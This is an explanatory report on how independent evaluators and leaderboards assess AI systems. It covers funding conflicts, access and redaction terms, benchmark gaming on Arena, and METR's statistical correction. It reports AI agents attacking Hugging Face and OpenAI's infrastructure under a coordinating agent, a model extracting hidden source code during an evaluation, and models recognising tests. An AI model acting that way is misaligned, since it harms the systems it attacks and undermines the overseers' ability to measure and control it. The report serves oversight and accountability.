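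Anthropic deserves credit for admitting this, but Accenture's reliance on Claude may be a bigger conflict of interest than the fee. Accenture is a huge consultancy that could survive losing one evaluation contract. According to Stanciuc, it is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. If its evaluators found something alarming about Claude, Accenture would have to explain to its own clients why it relied so heavily on the product. Anthropic wrote a month later that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture's heavy use of Claude at least raises the question of whether it depends on Anthropic operationally.

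METR is funded mainly by donations. Its listed supporters include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), several foundations, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and Britain's AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office. In August 2026, METR reported that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. That is a large sum for a nonprofit, but only about a third of what Anthropic alone expects to invest in evaluation capacity in an average year.

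METR accepts no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier AI companies. Earlier, Barnes had written in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI labs, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. An AI company's employees often own its shares, so a large group of such donors could have had much the same interests as the company.

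AI companies do give METR one gift, free use of their models, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. During the Hugging Face investigation, it used about $400,000 worth of free credits from OpenAI. METR discloses the free access, which probably matters less than a fee would because the credits pay for tests and not salaries. But if a company withdrew its credits, METR would have to find a lot of money to do the same work.

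Donors have interests too. Many of METR's supporters presumably give because they worry about losing control of AI, and they might lose interest if METR kept finding that everything was fine. There is little sign that this has distorted its conclusions so far. METR agreed with Anthropic several times in 2026 that the risk from current models was low, and still raised the $71 million. Donors probably have more influence over which questions anyone asks. A foundation that pays for research into rogue AI agents may not pay someone to check 40 approvals by a pharmacist.

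| Arrangement | Who can punish an unwelcome finding | Main weakness | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct fees | The developer, by hiring someone else | The assessor needs to keep its client | Anthropic and Accenture |
| Central pool | Whoever runs the pool | Developers might refuse to pay in, or gain control of the pool | The Gujarat trial |
| Grants | The donors | Money goes to the topics donors care about, and they can stop giving | METR |

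A pool would also need to take the choice of assessor away from developers. If developers paid into a fund but each still chose its own assessor, the assessor would still have to please the developer to get the next job. Gujarat's trial stopped factories from both choosing and paying their auditors, and an AI pool that changed only the payment would probably achieve much less.

### Access by invitation

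Developers decide which assessors get access, what they may examine and for how long, and whether to invite them back. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know, explicitly or implicitly, that their privileged access "comes at a cost".

In October 2026 Anthropic set out a scheme with three tiers, which Reuters described.

| Tier | What the evaluator can see | What the evaluator can publish |
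|---|---|---|
| 1 | Enough for a narrowly scoped investigation | Only what Anthropic approves |
| 2 | More information | Its findings, without approval; Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator can challenge in public |
| 3 | Roughly what an employee can see | Much the same as in tier 2 |

SecureBio is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and broader publication rights afterwards. The review is therefore also a trial of SecureBio, judged by the company whose report it is reviewing. Anthropic starts this way because a newcomer may misunderstand how its models work and publish something wrong, which is a reasonable concern. A developer could address it with a right of reply, which would let it dispute errors publicly but not block the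 report.

METR is the only evaluator in the top tier. Its six people inside Anthropic have company computers and office space. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), staff can talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk. The six may not access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture.

These exclusions have ordinary justifications, but they also limit what METR can find out. Without customer data, it can't independently check how often people misuse Claude. It also can't see legally privileged communications with lawyers, which may include a good part of the frank discussion inside a company after a serious incident.

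Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking supervision, in which regulators station examiners permanently inside the largest banks. The daily work is similar, but a bank, unlike Anthropic, can't decide to remove its examiners.

### Six days at OpenAI

The investigation of the Hugging Face hack shows how much a finding can depend on what the developer provides. OpenAI first invited two METR employees and one Redwood researcher for two days at the end of July. They returned on 5 and 6 August to ask how OpenAI had put the data together, and again on 15 and 16 August because their second private report had pointed out gaps.

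According to METR, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts of agents' work during the first two visits, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. For the last visit, OpenAI searched instead for agents that had used the main message board, and supplied 1,196 transcripts. The two sets overlapped, and together contained about 1,300 different transcripts.

The investigators had seen the word "PHASEONE" many times and taken it for a stage in one of the agents' projects. They learned from the extra data, on their third visit, that it was the name of an agent, usually one that had been assigning work to hundreds of others. If the investigation had ended after two days as planned, the public might have read an honest report that overlooked one of the main organisers.

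The investigators could not run the internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI told them that it had deactivated the model and that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators also could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to request each dataset. They estimated that they received records of a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. Because there was so much to read, they relied heavily on AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also taken part in the attack.

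On 28 July, the day before the first visit began, METR published its view of what such an investigation needs. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wanted investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. At OpenAI, the investigators spoke in some depth with nine researchers, eventually got most of the transcripts, and could run Sol but not the model that did most of the damage.

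OpenAI also set the period under investigation, from 26 June to 13 July. By OpenAI's own account, agents went on to compromise the company's infrastructure between 13 and 19 July. The scope excluded this, along with the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the company's plans for fixing the problems. A narrow scope is reasonable for three people with six days, but it left the public with only OpenAI's word for the events of the following week, which were arguably more alarming.

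OpenAI let the investigators describe the scope and terms of their work, but could redact any other non-public information. Their private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 of these in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased others in curly brackets. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the internal model. According to a statement at the top of the report, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the text notes it.

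In response to other feedback from OpenAI, the investigators changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone, but kept their conclusions. They admitted that they worried a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after the next serious incident, and that this worry affected how they drafted and redacted the report. METR had acknowledged similar pressure in its Frontier Risk Report.

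This is unusually candid. It also suggests that a developer can soften a report without formal power, because the assessors want to be invited back. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* put all the blame on OpenAI, for demanding very restrictive terms and then taking full credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access that America's National Transportation Safety Board gets after a crash, and wanted the law to require it if companies would not grant it voluntarily.

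The investigators praised OpenAI's openness. Their praise has some basis, because OpenAI invited them back twice to fill gaps in the data, which a company that wanted to hide the incident would be unlikely to do.

### When employees talk to assessors

Much of what an embedded evaluator learns comes from talking to the developer's staff. An employee can explain that a reassuring chart leaves out the worst week, even if no document mentions the omission. A developer whose staff are afraid to talk can therefore restrict an evaluator's access even if it shares every file.

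People who follow AI auditing paid attention when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in October 2026. The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports both sides' accounts. OpenAI alleged a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on sensitive information. The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

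Outsiders can't settle this from the public statements. It would help to know what the researchers told METR, whether OpenAI had authorised METR to receive it, and whether the company had treated similar breaches the same way when METR was not involved. Both sides could be partly right, since an employee can break a genuine confidentiality rule while giving an assessor information it needs. Even if OpenAI's account is correct, some of its staff may now hesitate to answer an evaluator's questions.

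On 14 October, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. In November, OpenAI agreed to let six people from Apollo Research work inside the company for four months, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will study whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors.

Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes these terms. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can tell readers so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule has some merit, because an employee may be mistaken or repeating gossip, but it also means Apollo may be unable to publish anything from a frank conversation unless OpenAI attests to what was said or a document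 happens to confirm it.

### Bargaining over the right to publish

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Within days, OpenAI agreed that assessors should have "editorial independence". But two people told Reuters that both companies were still privately seeking strict control over publication as late as 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had apparently progressed.

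The companies feared that embedded evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. Reuters also saw an existing contract under which an evaluator could not publish confidential information without the company's consent. Such clauses are common in business, but they matter more here because nearly everything an evaluator learns inside a lab is confidential at first.

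Anthropic replied that the report did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI replied that it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said that it normally redacted confidential information and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

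Neither reply flatly contradicts the report. Anthropic confirmed that it had the right to approve newcomers, and OpenAI's denial covered only the full text of reports, so it did not rule out considerable control over parts of them.

OpenAI's description of its normal practice also differs from the terms of its pilot review with METR and Redwood that summer. The two researchers could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI had someone accompany them on site, and they used company devices that stayed in the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report on the weaknesses they found in its monitoring, but the evaluators had agreed that the public would get only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and Reuters reported that the evaluators could not independently disclose those redactions.

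A company has a good reason not to publish 61 pages about how to get past its monitoring, but the ban on disclosing redactions is harder to defend. Readers who know that something is missing can be more careful, and a note such as "OpenAI removed two passages here" would give an attacker little help. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

The November agreements are better on this point. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but it can't ask for redactions just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Transluce and Goodfire at the same time. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will mainly report to OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract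 work. He also argues that the programme falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

### Why redaction is different from editorial control

Suppose an auditor of the medicines chatbot writes, "The safety monitor missed 30 of 100 lethal doses because it checks only the first line of each answer. We consider it inadequate." If the developer removes the explanation about the first line because it fears that someone will exploit the flaw, that is redaction. Readers still learn that the monitor failed, and if the auditor marks the gap, they know that part of the explanation is missing. If the developer changes "inadequate" to "promising but incomplete", or stops publication, it has exercised editorial control, and readers no longer know what the auditor thinks.

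When almost everything counts as confidential, a company's right to protect secrets can include a right to suppress verdicts, as OpenAI's did in METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. A company can also redact selectively, removing damaging evidence and leaving reassuring evidence. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo forbids redacting a finding merely because it is unfavourable, but a company can usually find a commercial reason to remove an embarrassing number.

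The terms of four recent projects show how much these rights vary:

| Project | What the developer can remove | What the assessor can tell readers about it |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face investigation, August 2026 | Any non-public information except the scope and terms | That information is missing, in wording agreed with OpenAI, or in a general statement at the top |
| Pilot review of OpenAI's monitoring, October 2026 | Sensitive information | Nothing, unless OpenAI agrees |
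| METR inside Anthropic, from October 2026 | Information in narrow categories defined in advance | That information is missing, and whether METR thinks the redaction was justified |
| Apollo inside OpenAI, from November 2026 | Confidential information, but not just because it is unfavourable | How the redactions affect its conclusions |

METR used its right to judge redactions in its March review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report. METR (2026) counted five redactions, four of which Anthropic had labelled as protecting intellectual property. METR pointed out that one of those four was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property. It thought that publishing the redacted material would have harmed Anthropic somewhat without telling the public much more about the risk. Readers had to rely on METR's judgment here, which was still better than relying on Anthropic's.

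Readers lost far more to redaction in METR's November review of the pace of Anthropic's research. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) had said a few weeks earlier that the company would not be able to silence its evaluators. This was true of METR's conclusions, which Anthropic did not block, but much less so of the evidence behind them.

This is partly because the two reviews asked different questions. An assessor can usually explain whether a safety monitor works without revealing how to build the model. But evidence of how much AI is speeding up a company's research may consist of the methods and measurements its rivals most want. Limiting redactions to narrow categories doesn't solve this, because the most important evidence may fall within those categories.

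Trade secrets deserve some weight, because a few details about training can be worth a great deal to a competitor and the same nonprofit may work inside several competing labs. Thieves also target assessors. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. A leak could also make the world less safe if it helped every lab develop AI faster, which was one of Anthropic's reasons for the November redactions.

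But those reasons are much stronger grounds for keeping methods secret than for withholding a conclusion or hiding the fact that something was redacted. A developer could also let a second assessor read the complete report and state publicly whether the evidence supports the verdict. This would add to the risk of a leak, but readers would no longer have to rely on a single organisation's judgement about evidence that nobody else can see.

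### What the letter demands and the accord leaves open

In September 2026, evaluators published minimum conditions for their work in a letter that more than 200 researchers have signed, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI. According to Reuters, the signatories want evaluators to control their own findings, to have wide access inside the labs and to be protected from retaliation. These conditions would make some signatories' work easier and more influential, but they also address problems that METR and others have described in their reports.

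Protection from retaliation is probably the hardest to guarantee. A developer can punish an evaluator by not inviting it again, without having to give a reason. A promise of access for several years would help, because an unwelcome first report would not end the relationship.

Late that month, President Donald Trump and leading AI executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that lists four safety measures. In one of them, the companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Trump has called the accord "morally binding", but it does not explain how to conduct the evaluations. The companies can therefore still decide whom to hire, who pays, what the evaluators see and what they may publish.

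OpenAI presented its November agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz finds this plausible but maintains that the agreements fall short of Altman's earlier promise. The accord has so little detail that a company could probably make the same claim about an evaluator it had chosen and paid, and whose report it had the right to approve.

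## Can a developer raise its rating without improving its system?

A developer can raise its rating without improving its system by entering many versions and publishing only the best result, training the system on the rater's questions, tuning it to the rater's preferences, or submitting a version that differs from the product. The system may also behave better when it recognises a test.

The first method works even when none of the versions is better than the others. The medicines chatbot gave 14 dangerous answers to 2,000 questions. Suppose its developer makes 27 versions that give dangerous answers equally often overall but give them to different questions. By chance, some will give fewer than 14 dangerous answers and others more, and the best will typically give about 7. The developer could then advertise about half the true error rate without misreporting any result.

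The best-documented dispute over this practice concerns Arena, the public leaderboard that was first called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena.

### How Arena turns votes into scores

Arena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. Users ask their own questions and vote on answers from two unnamed models. Arena then reveals the models' names and, according to its *FAQ*, ignores any votes cast after that point.

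A simple count of wins would favour models that happened to face weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that estimates the strength of every competitor from all the results together. On Arena's scale it can be written as:

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400))

P is the chance that a user prefers the first model to the second, and R₁ and R₂ are their scores. Arena chooses the scores that best fit the votes it has collected.

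If one model scores 1,300 and another 1,200, users should prefer the first about 64% of the time. If a third model scores 1,100, users should prefer the second to it 64% of the time and the first to it 76% of the time, even if they have never compared the first and third directly. A 20-point lead means winning only about 53% of votes, so models ranked next to each other are often nearly equal.

The method works only if the votes are a fair sample of each model's performance, the questions stay comparable over time, and a chain of shared opponents connects all the models.

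### The paper's claims and Arena's replies

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued that Arena had broken these conditions in ways that favoured a few large companies. They drew on about 2 million battles (Arena's term for its paired contests) and studied 243 models from 42 developers, mainly between January 2024 and April 2025.

To find models that developers were testing in secret, the researchers also collected 5,864 battles from January to March 2025 and asked the models who had made them. On the main leaderboard, 27 unnamed models appeared to be Meta's, 10 Google's and 7 Amazon's. Meta was about to release its Llama 4 models. These counts are approximate because a model can be wrong about its maker. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had an interest in the outcome because its own models were on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this.

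Arena answered in LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*.

| Claim | Arena's reply |
|---|---|
| A few developers could test many versions privately and publish only the best, under an unstated policy | Its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and any developer could test as many versions as capacity allowed |
| OpenAI and Google received 20.4% and 19.2% of the data, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7% | It shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to improve users' experience. Open models had a 40.9% share |
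| 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing, but Arena's code listed only 47 as retired | It would mark retired models clearly |
| Two identical copies of a Cohere model scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them | The margins of error overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise |
| Private testing could add about 100 points to a score | That figure came from a simulation with arbitrary settings. The real gain was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and it would shrink to zero |
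| Training on Arena data more than doubled a model's win rate | The experiment used 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, not Arena's human voters |

Both sides are partly right about private testing. Arena had published rules for unreleased models, but in its reply it promised that a future policy would explicitly let every developer test several versions. A small developer that read the old rules could easily have missed that this was allowed. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic labs.

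The dispute over open models' share of the data is mostly about how models are classified. Singh and colleagues count "open-weight" models separately from those with standard open-source licences, which received another 8.9% of the data. Together, the two groups received 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

Arena included some models in far more battles than others. On their busiest days, one Google model and one OpenAI model each appeared in about 34% of the battles the researchers sampled, while Reka's model never exceeded 3.3%. These figures are rough because the samples contained only 100 to 150 battles a day. Extra battles make a model's score more precise, not higher, but they also show its developer more of the questions that Arena's users ask.

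Removal rates differed modestly between groups. About 80% of proprietary models had dropped out of regular use, compared with 88% of open-weight and 89% of open-source models. Removal matters more because the mix of questions changes. Russian questions rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024, so a model that was good at Russian but was removed early would have kept a score based mostly on English. When Singh and colleagues simulated four models and removed one halfway through such a shift, the ranking changed. They chose the win rates themselves, so the simulation shows that removals can distort a ranking but not how much they distorted Arena's.

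### How much the best of many gains

Noise could explain the gap between the scores of Cohere's identical copies, as Arena said, but a developer that can publish the higher score and withdraw the lower one benefits from that noise.

Suppose a developer enters several equally good versions of its system, and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points. Arena's scores vary by about this much when each version has 1,200 votes against well-matched opponents. The top score among 10 versions will then be about 15 points above the average, and the top score among 27 will be about 20 points above it.

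The expected gain is the standard deviation multiplied by a number that depends on how many versions compete (about 1.54 for 10 versions and 2.00 for 27). Singh and colleagues use a common approximation for that number, √(2 ln N), where N is the number of versions. Here it gives gains of 21 and 26 points, which are too high.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to about equally good versions. With 50 versions and 3,000 votes each, the standard deviation falls to 6.3 points, and the expected gain is about 14 points. The paper's shortcut gives 18, and Arena's own analysis gives 11.

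The paper's much larger figures assume that the versions really differ. They are also inconsistent, with a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and 50 points from 20 in another. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note setting out Arena's objections, points out that the result depends entirely on how much difference the researchers assumed.

New votes remove a bonus that came from luck. If Arena pools them with the old votes, a 20-point bonus based on 1,200 votes falls to about 10 points after 1,200 new votes, 5 after 3,600 and 2 after 10,800. If Arena dropped the old votes, the bonus would on average vanish at once, though the new score would be noisy at first. Arena has dropped old votes at least once. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, which gives no reason, it rescored Claude Fable 5 on four leaderboards in July 2026 using only votes from 1 July onwards. The bonus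 still matters while it lasts, because a new model gets most of its publicity in its first days.

More votes cannot remove a real difference between versions. Suppose the versions' true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, and luck adds variation of the same size. The best of 27 versions will then look about 28 points better than the average. About 14 of those points are luck and will disappear as more votes come in, but the other 14 will stay. Cohere tested two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models ranked between them. Some of that gap could be noise.

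Arena considers the lasting part harmless because helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job. That is reasonable if Arena's voters want the same things as everyone else, but they may not. Singh and colleagues mention a set of 33,000 Arena conversations in which dozens of questions were about Star Trek and none mentioned Chaucer. A developer with 27 entries can pick the version that best suits these voters, an advantage that an equally good rival with one entry doesn't have.

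### Training on the test and pleasing the judge

Singh and colleagues also measured what a developer could gain by training on Arena's data. They trained three copies of a small Cohere model, varying only the share of training examples that came from Arena. They compared each copy with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena's users. They also tested each copy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

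| Share of training examples from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The model became much better at Arena's kind of question but no more knowledgeable. Arena's objection that an AI judged the answers is fair. ArenaHard's results normally have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's human rankings, but this might not hold for a model trained on Arena-style questions. So the experiment is good evidence that such training raises a model's score on a similar test, but weaker evidence of how much it would raise the model's score on Arena itself.

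Arena's constant supply of new questions offers some protection, but less than it seems to. Of the questions that Cohere's models received through Arena in December 2024, 7.3% were repeated word for word in January.

A developer can also tune a model to present its answers in the style voters prefer. In August 2024, LMSYS (2024), the academic group that then ran the leaderboard, introduced "style control", which estimates how much an answer's length and its use of headings, bold type and lists each sway votes, and removes those effects from the score. It cannot remove the effect of anything that Arena doesn't measure, such as flattery.

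In May 2026 Arena found that two more factors unrelated to quality had influenced votes from ordinary chats that it had converted into battles. Voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena now corrects for both.

### When the test and the product differ

Llama 4 is the clearest case of a rated version that differed from the product. The conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that Meta tested 27 private versions before making one public, which ranked second. This was an "experimental" version of Llama 4 Maverick. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised this version to appeal to human preferences. Arena then tested the downloadable version of Maverick, which ranked 32nd.

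More votes for the experimental version might have narrowed that gap, but luck of the size calculated above could hardly explain 30 places. Anyone who chose Maverick for its ranking would have got a different model from the one the voters liked.

A model can also behave differently in testing than in real use simply because it recognises the test. Apollo Research had this concern about Claude Sonnet 4.5. In 2025, Needham and colleagues measured how well models recognise tests, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one from a test and one from real use, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would have picked out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Newer models are probably better at this. The result does not show that models behave differently when they recognise a test.

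Arena uses this problem to argue for its own approach, which relies on questions from ordinary users. In its October 2026 funding announcement, quoted in IT之家's *短短 10 个月几乎翻倍，AI 模型评测平台 Arena 估值升至 31 亿美元*, it claimed that fixed benchmarks fail once models detect that they are being tested. Users' questions should be harder to recognise as a test, but Arena has a commercial reason to emphasise this.

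### What Arena has changed

Since September 2025, Arena has marked a model's score as "preliminary" if the model was tested anonymously before release. The label stays until the model has enough fresh votes. Arena had first promised a similar label only for models whose developer tested more than 10 versions in parallel, and it was to remove that label once the model had 2,000 fresh votes. The new rule covers more models but doesn't define "enough".

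Arena also keeps a public list of retired models. It shows each model's rank with the best and worst ranks that its margin of error allows, as Arena's *ranking method* explains. Readers can therefore see when first and third place are effectively tied.

Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets developers test multiple versions before release, receive the results privately and withdraw a version. The policy sets no limit on this testing except Arena's capacity. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score permanently and to cap private testing, suggesting three versions at a time, but Arena has adopted neither proposal. However, once Arena starts testing a model that is already public, it will not stop, and it publishes the score.

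In June 2026 Arena expanded beyond ranking chat answers with Agent Arena, which scores how models behave while they carry out tasks. In October it added an Alignment Index, which checks for unauthorised actions and false claims of having finished a task. Such measures can accidentally reward the wrong behaviour. Until the end of September, Agent Arena's "steerability" score measured only whether a model fixed a mistake after the user corrected it. Making more mistakes therefore gave a model more chances to earn credit, while a model that made none earned no credit.

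The leaderboard is free to use, and Arena makes money by selling evaluations. LMArena (2026) announced in January that it worked with OpenAI, Google and xAI, which it also ranks, so it faces some of the same financial pressure as other paid assessors. These companies use its evaluations to fit their models to users' preferences, which could also help them win votes. Arena's annualised revenue had reached $100 million by June, and in October it raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to UA.News' *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation*.

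### Which defences would work

A limit on private versions would shrink the bonus without removing it. With a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest-rated of three equally good versions would still look about 8 points better than the average, compared with 20 for the highest-rated of 27. A rich developer could also get around the limit by paying its own panel to compare versions before entering any. That would cost more than using Arena's volunteers, and the panel's tastes might differ from theirs.

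Disclosing every version tested would let readers adjust for the selection themselves. If they know that a score is the best of 27, they can discount it, and if they can see all 27 scores, they can also tell whether the best one stood out. Developers want to keep unreleased models secret, but Arena could publish the scores under the codenames it already uses.

Statisticians need this information too. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, show that leaderboards tend to overstate how good their top models are even when nobody tries to game them, because a model usually needs some luck as well as ability to come first. They estimate the overstatement by repeatedly redrawing the test's tasks at random, then adjust the scores and sort the models into tiers. But their method assumes a fixed pool of models. A rater that applied it only to the published scores would presumably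 correct too little, because it would leave out the 26 versions the developer discarded.

Hidden tests make it harder to train on the questions, but they do little against repeated attempts. A developer that enters 27 versions in a hidden test and sees every score can still choose the luckiest. The questions are also hard to keep secret, because a developer that runs its model on its own servers receives each one when the rater asks it. To prevent this, the rater would need to run the model itself, get an enforceable promise that the developer will not keep the questions, or write new questions for each test. Even then, the model may find hidden information that the developer cannot, as GPT-5.6 Sol did when it extracted hidden source code during METR's evaluation. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from spotting bad questions.

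Retesting the released version is probably the most useful of the four, because it deals with both lucky scores and substituted models. It works best if the rater uses only new results and doesn't publish a rank until it has enough of them. It would do little about a model tuned to the voters' tastes, since the released version would please them too.

The rater also has to make sure that it is testing the real product. Arena's current policy requires developers to confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical, but only if they use its early-release route. Its April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, also let the developer of a public model choose a system prompt, the standing instructions that shape a model's answers. The current policy does not mention this option. A rater could check further by buying access under an ordinary customer's name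 and comparing the answers with those it gets through the developer's official connection.

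## How do auditors and raters find and correct their own errors?

A rater can publish a wrong score even when it tests the right product and nobody tries to game the result. The best remedy depends on where the mistake arose.

| Where the error arises | Example with the medicines chatbot | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Test item | The answer key gives the wrong maximum dose for a drug | Fix or drop the question, rescore every chatbot and give the test a new version number |
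| Fact about a company | The rater overlooks a published privacy policy | Right of reply before publication, or a dated correction after it |
| Statistics | A program miscalculates the error rate from accurate records | Rerun the calculation and publish the old and new results with the date |
| Judgement | A panel gives a thin safety plan a B | Appeal to people who did not set the grade |
| Presentation | A chart shows two tied chatbots as first and second | Redraw the chart and tell people who may have copied it |

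Sometimes a rater can't repair a result and has to withdraw it, for instance because developers have trained their systems on the questions.

Factual errors are much easier to find than statistical ones. A company will usually complain about a wrong fact as soon as it sees one, but a statistical mistake can stay in a program for a long time because the wrong results look as plausible as the right ones.

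### METR's correction of 3 March 2026

METR corrected a statistical mistake in its time-horizon chart on 3 March 2026. METR gives each model about 230 tasks, typically with eight attempts at each, and fits the logistic curve described earlier to the results. In a technical note written after the correction, METR explains that the curve has two adjustable numbers: the 50% time horizon, h, and the slope, b, which sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer.

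METR's program should have chosen the h and b that made the recorded results most likely. Instead, it maximised 10 × L − b², where L is a weighted log-likelihood, a measure of how well the curve fits the results. The b² term penalises steep slopes. Statisticians often add such a penalty, called regularisation, to stop a curve from fitting random variation in a small sample. But this one pulled every slope towards zero. A slope of zero would mean that a model did equally well on tasks of any length, and METR had no reason to expect that.

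Suppose a strong model succeeds at 70% of three-hour tasks. With a slope of 0.6, its curve falls to 50% at 12.3 hours. If the penalty flattens the slope to 0.53, the curve doesn't reach 50% until 14.8 hours, but it drops below 80% sooner, at 1.1 hours instead of 1.2. METR's real results followed this pattern, with 50% horizons too high for strong models and 80% horizons generally too low. Weak models fail most of the tasks, so their results mainly determine the part of the curve below 50%, and the penalty tended to lower their 50% horizons.

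The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, so a corrected horizon of 12 hours could have been as high as 15 hours before.

The slope matters even more for the 80% horizon:

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/b)

If the 50% horizon is 12 hours, a slope of 0.6 gives an 80% horizon of about 1.2 hours, and a slope of 0.8 gives 2.1 hours. METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 imply a slope of about 0.6. The difference matters to someone deciding which tasks to give a model, but the 50% horizon, the figure people usually quote, doesn't show it.

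METR disclosed the mistake in two places. The update list on its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has a one-line entry for 3 March: "Corrected a regularization mistake that affected our measurements." The technical note gives the size and direction of the change, with a chart of the old and new estimates for every model. METR has also published its analysis code and data, so other people can check the fix. This is good disclosure for statisticians, but a journalist who read only the list would not have learned how much the estimates changed or in which direction.

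### Uncertainties larger than the mistake

After finding one clear mistake, METR looked for others. It found several choices that were not clearly wrong but could matter more than the penalty had.

| Source of uncertainty | Possible effect on recent models' 50% horizons |
|---|---|
| Which tasks happen to be in the test | Often a factor of two in either direction |
| The shape of the curve | Up to 35% lower with other reasonable curves |
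| Including tasks that are public | 40% lower for Opus 4.6 without them, but little change for most models |
| Errors in the human times | Perhaps 30% lower for the strongest models, with anything from 0 to 60% possible |

The oddest result came from the shape of the curve. Opus 4.6 occasionally fails tasks that should be very easy. When METR altered the data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved. This happened because the curve no longer had to be flat enough to allow for failures on trivial tasks. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

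About 15% of METR's tasks are public. Without them, the time horizon of Opus 4.6 falls from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because the model did so well on a few public machine-learning tasks. Those tasks might have been in its training data, so METR asked Anthropic, which said it had not trained on them. METR also ran simple checks and found no sign that the model had memorised them. METR thinks the scores are legitimate and that the drop shows how much a few tasks can change the estimate.

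The figures for how long tasks take humans are also rough. When nobody has completed a task under timed conditions, a researcher estimates how long it would take a person, and METR estimates that about 80% of these figures are within a factor of four of the true time. The longest tasks are probably the most overestimated, since extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. That would inflate the time horizons of the strongest models.

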